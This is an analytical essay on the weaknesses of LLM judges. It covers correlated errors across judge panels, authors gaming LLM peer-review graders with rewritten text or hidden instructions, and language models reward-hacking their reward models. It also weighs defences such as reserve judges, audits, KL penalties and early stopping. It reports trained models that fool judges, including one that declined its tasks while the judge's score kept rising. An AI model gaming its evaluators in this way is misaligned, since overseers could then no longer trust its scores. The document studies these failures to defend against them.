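The three strongest judges came from different companies, yet all three erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Using judges from several companies therefore adds less independence than a conference might expect. Errors of frontier models and small open models correlated at only 0.07, so combining the two groups doubled the number of independent judges the panel was equivalent to. But the combined panel was still less accurate than the three strongest models alone, because independent judges help only if they are accurate enough. On a second dataset, about safety, the frontier models were little more accurate than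 the small ones, and the combined panel did best.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, also found that nine models from seven families were worth about 2.2 independent judges, and that five of them provided 90% of that. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The best single model did about as well as the whole panel or better. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never agree on a wrong answer. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

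Baumann and colleagues used manuscripts, which neither of these studies did, and measured how similar the texts of different reviews of the same paper were. Similarity was 0.88 for AI reviews and 0.81 for human ones. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in human reviews appeared in reviews of fewer than 1%. A second AI reviewer is therefore likely to add less new criticism than a second person would.

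Correlations between judges' errors on ordinary work may also understate the problem, since authors and training programs search for text that exploits the errors judges share. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each of three tasks, combining five random starts for the initial training on general text with five for the later training on preferences. The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary data but disagreed about answers that a language model had optimised for one of them. Models that shared the same initial training disagreed less, so they gave less protection as a group.

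Eisenstein and colleagues found that rewarding a language model with the combined score of five reward models reduced gaming, especially when the five differed in their initial training. Some gaming remained because all five had learned some of the same errors. For example, summarisers trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, while those trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long. Using the lowest of the five scores generally worked worse than alternatives such as the average or the median. Using the minimum would force an author to satisfy every judge, but one judge's quirk could then give a good paper a low score.

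*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports the same limit with language models as judges. Training on school mathematics problems went more smoothly with several judges than with one. But eventually the share of correct answers fell while the panel's reward kept rising.

A low error correlation doesn't prove that a panel is safe either. Hossain and colleagues show that when a weakness affects only some of the judges, the measured correlation can fall even as the majority vote becomes less reliable. They recommend using a small set of examples with trustworthy answers to find which mistakes the judges share. A conference could build such a set from manuscripts with planted flaws and rewritten versions of the same manuscripts.

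### Keeping one judge in reserve

A judge that authors and training programs can't consult is harder to optimise against than one added to a panel they can consult. Eisenstein and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which Bai and others trained two reward models on separate halves of the preference data. One guided the training of a language model, while the other only measured the results. Both scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the language model moved away from its starting point. The two reward models had the same pretraining data, so the gap may have understated the problem.

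In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, 0.88 points of a 1.42-point gain transferred between LLMs. If gains transfer at that rate, a reserve judge would remove less than half of the inflation. A judge that shared few weaknesses with the models authors use would remove more, but a weak model chosen only because it is different would add its own errors.

Authors can also learn what the reserve judge scores highly if a conference rejects papers with a high public score and a low reserve score. They learn slowly because each submission produces only one decision, and the conference can replace the judge between years.

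### Should the judge be secret?

Wilder wants every system used in peer review to be openly accessible and easy for outsiders to replicate. Researchers could then study which topics and methods a system favours before it shapes a field. Baumann and colleagues want conferences to disclose how they use any AI tool, including its prompts and model versions, so that others can audit it for biases. A secret grader could systematically underrate a type of research for years, and the authors affected might never find out.

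The argument for secrecy is that an open grader lets any author practise on an exact copy. In Kaneko's experiment, access to the scores more than doubled the gain from paraphrasing. An author with an open grader also knows exactly when to stop, while someone who guesses the model may waste time on changes that don't affect the real score.

But on the present evidence, keeping the grader secret would remove only part of the gain from rewriting text to suit it. Authors have only a few leading models to guess from, and part of the gain transfers even when they guess wrong. Secrets can also leak, which gives an advantage to people with the right contacts. If everyone can use the grader, students without those contacts can at least practise too. Secrecy would also make independent audits much harder.

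A conference could publish everything about its grader after making its decisions. That would allow an audit without giving that year's authors a copy to practise on, but any bias would be found only after it had affected decisions. The conference would also have to change the grader every year, or authors would use the published one to practise for the next conference.

### Random judges and limited practice

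A conference could also publish a list of graders and draw one at random for each paper. Outsiders could audit every grader on the list, but authors wouldn't know which one to write for. With three graders and the gains above, a paper tuned to one of them would gain (1.42 + 0.88 + 0.88)/3, or about 1.06 points on average, a quarter less than if the author knew which grader to expect. Authors would adapt by tuning to all three at once, and would still gain from weaknesses the graders share.

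Random assignment would also make the decisions depend more on luck. On the same 60 papers, GPT reviewers gave an average score of 7.3 and Claude reviewers gave 6.1. Unless the conference corrected for this difference, a paper assigned to GPT would score 1.2 points higher on average, about as much as it would gain from eight rounds of rewriting. Even after a correction, the models would disagree about individual papers.

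Limiting how often authors can consult the official grader would stop only methods that make many requests. A limit of 100 per paper would block Kaneko's method, which made about 2,000, but not the program in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, which needed at most 27 reviews, or the rewriting by Baumann and colleagues, which needed one. A limit low enough to stop those two would also deprive honest authors of feedback that might expose a broken proof. Authors who run out of requests can also practise on a similar model, whose use no conference can limit.

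Hiding the score but showing the written review wouldn't help much either. Teo and colleagues had GPT-4.1 guess the scores of human reviews from their text alone, and its guesses correlated with the real scores at 0.68 to 0.78. An author could use such guesses to compare drafts, and would still have the review's complaints to work from.

### How many papers to audit

Some gaming breaks rules, such as describing experiments that nobody ran or hiding instructions in the file. An auditor can ask for the raw data and logs or inspect the file, and the conference can punish the author. Let *g* be the amount by which gaming raises the chance of acceptance, *a* the share of papers that the conference audits, *d* the chance that an audit detects gaming, and *L* the penalty, measured in lost acceptances. The expected penalty is *adL*, so gaming stops paying when

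*a* ≥ *g*/(*dL*)

In Wilder's example, guaranteed approval from the LLM raises a borderline paper's chance of acceptance from 50% to 75%, so *g* is 0.25. If an audit detects gaming half the time and the penalty is equivalent to losing two acceptances, the conference has to audit at least 0.25/(0.5 × 2), or a quarter of all papers. For the 19,490 papers under review at ICLR 2026, that is about 4,900 audits. If authors learn to hide their gaming and detection falls to 25%, the conference has to audit at least half the papers.

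False accusations also raise the share of papers that must be audited. If audits wrongly condemn 5% of honest papers, honest authors risk the penalty too, so gaming adds only 45 percentage points to the risk of being penalized in an audit, and the required share rises to 28%. At that rate, ICLR would wrongly punish about 270 papers even if every author were honest.

Auditing only the papers that are about to be accepted requires fewer audits. A gamed borderline paper reaches that stage 75% of the time, so the conference has to audit 0.25/(0.75 × 0.5 × 2), or a third, of those papers. If it accepts 32% of submissions, that is about 11% of all papers, or about 2,100 at ICLR. The calculation assumes that authors know the audit rate and weigh the risk sensibly, which someone desperate for a publication may not do.

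### When there is nothing to punish

Penalties can't deter an author who uses only permitted edits, because the penalty *L* is zero however often audits happen. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* points out that even a perfect detector would have no clear target, so a new rule against such edits would be hard to enforce. An audit therefore has to correct the score rather than penalize the author.

Suppose each audit replaces the LLM's vote with that of an expert whom the framing doesn't influence. An author whose paper is audited loses the advantage but faces no further penalty, so the expected gain falls from *g* to *g*(1 − *a*), where *a* is the share of papers audited. Auditing a quarter of the papers lowers the gain from 0.25 to about 0.19, so authors still benefit from gaming. Unlike a penalty, which can also deter authors whose papers nobody checks, this correction affects only the audited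 papers.

The conference can save work by correcting only the cases in which the LLM's vote decides the outcome. In Wilder's example, this happens when the two human reviewers disagree, which is half the time for a borderline paper. If a third person then decides, the paper's chance of acceptance returns to 50% regardless of the LLM's score, and the paper needs 2.5 human reviews on average instead of three. But the conference could save the same half a review without an LLM, by asking for a third review only when the first two disagree. The LLM's comments might still help the reviewers, but its score would no longer affect the decision.

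A smaller audit could compare LLM scores with those of blind experts on a random sample to estimate how far the conference should raise its threshold. Raising it would still penalise authors who didn't rewrite.

### Defences during training

A developer who trains a model against a judge controls the optimisation, and so has options that a conference lacks. The most common is a *KL penalty*, which lowers the reward as the model moves away from its starting point. Training then maximises

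average reward − λ × KL divergence

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the ideal solution, the probability of each answer is its original probability multiplied by exp(*r*/λ), where *r* is its reward, and then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. If one answer scores a point higher than another, its odds against the other rise by a factor of about 2.7 when λ is 1, and about 148 when λ is 0.2.

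A penalty on distance from the starting model limits overoptimisation, but it applies equally whether an answer earned its extra reward through quality or through the judge's error. A strong penalty therefore also prevents real improvement. Eisenstein and colleagues note that the penalty doesn't directly address the reward model's errors. They found that it complements combining several reward models, which gave more reward for the same distance from the starting model.

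With *early stopping*, the developer ends training when a separate measure of quality stops improving. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the model trained with a weak judge lost a quarter of its gain after step 200, and stopping there would have prevented the loss. Stopping early can't make the peak higher, and it depends on noticing the peak. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, the falling share of correct answers showed when to stop, because each mathematics problem had a known answer. For essays, the separate measure is usually another judge, which the model may also have learned to fool. When the model declined its tasks, the independent judge's score kept rising, so a developer who relied on that judge would have had no reason to stop.

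Developers can also collect human ratings of the model's latest answers and retrain the judge on them. Training leads the model to produce answers unlike any the judge learned from, and the other two methods don't address this cause of gaming. New ratings can teach the judge to give a recently discovered trick a low score.

Refreshing a grader requires a new round of human work every time the model changes. It also can't correct errors that the human raters share, such as a preference for confident answers that they have no time to check. And it removes only the tricks that raters have recognised, much as ETS's flag caught BABEL essays but left the weakness they exploited in place.
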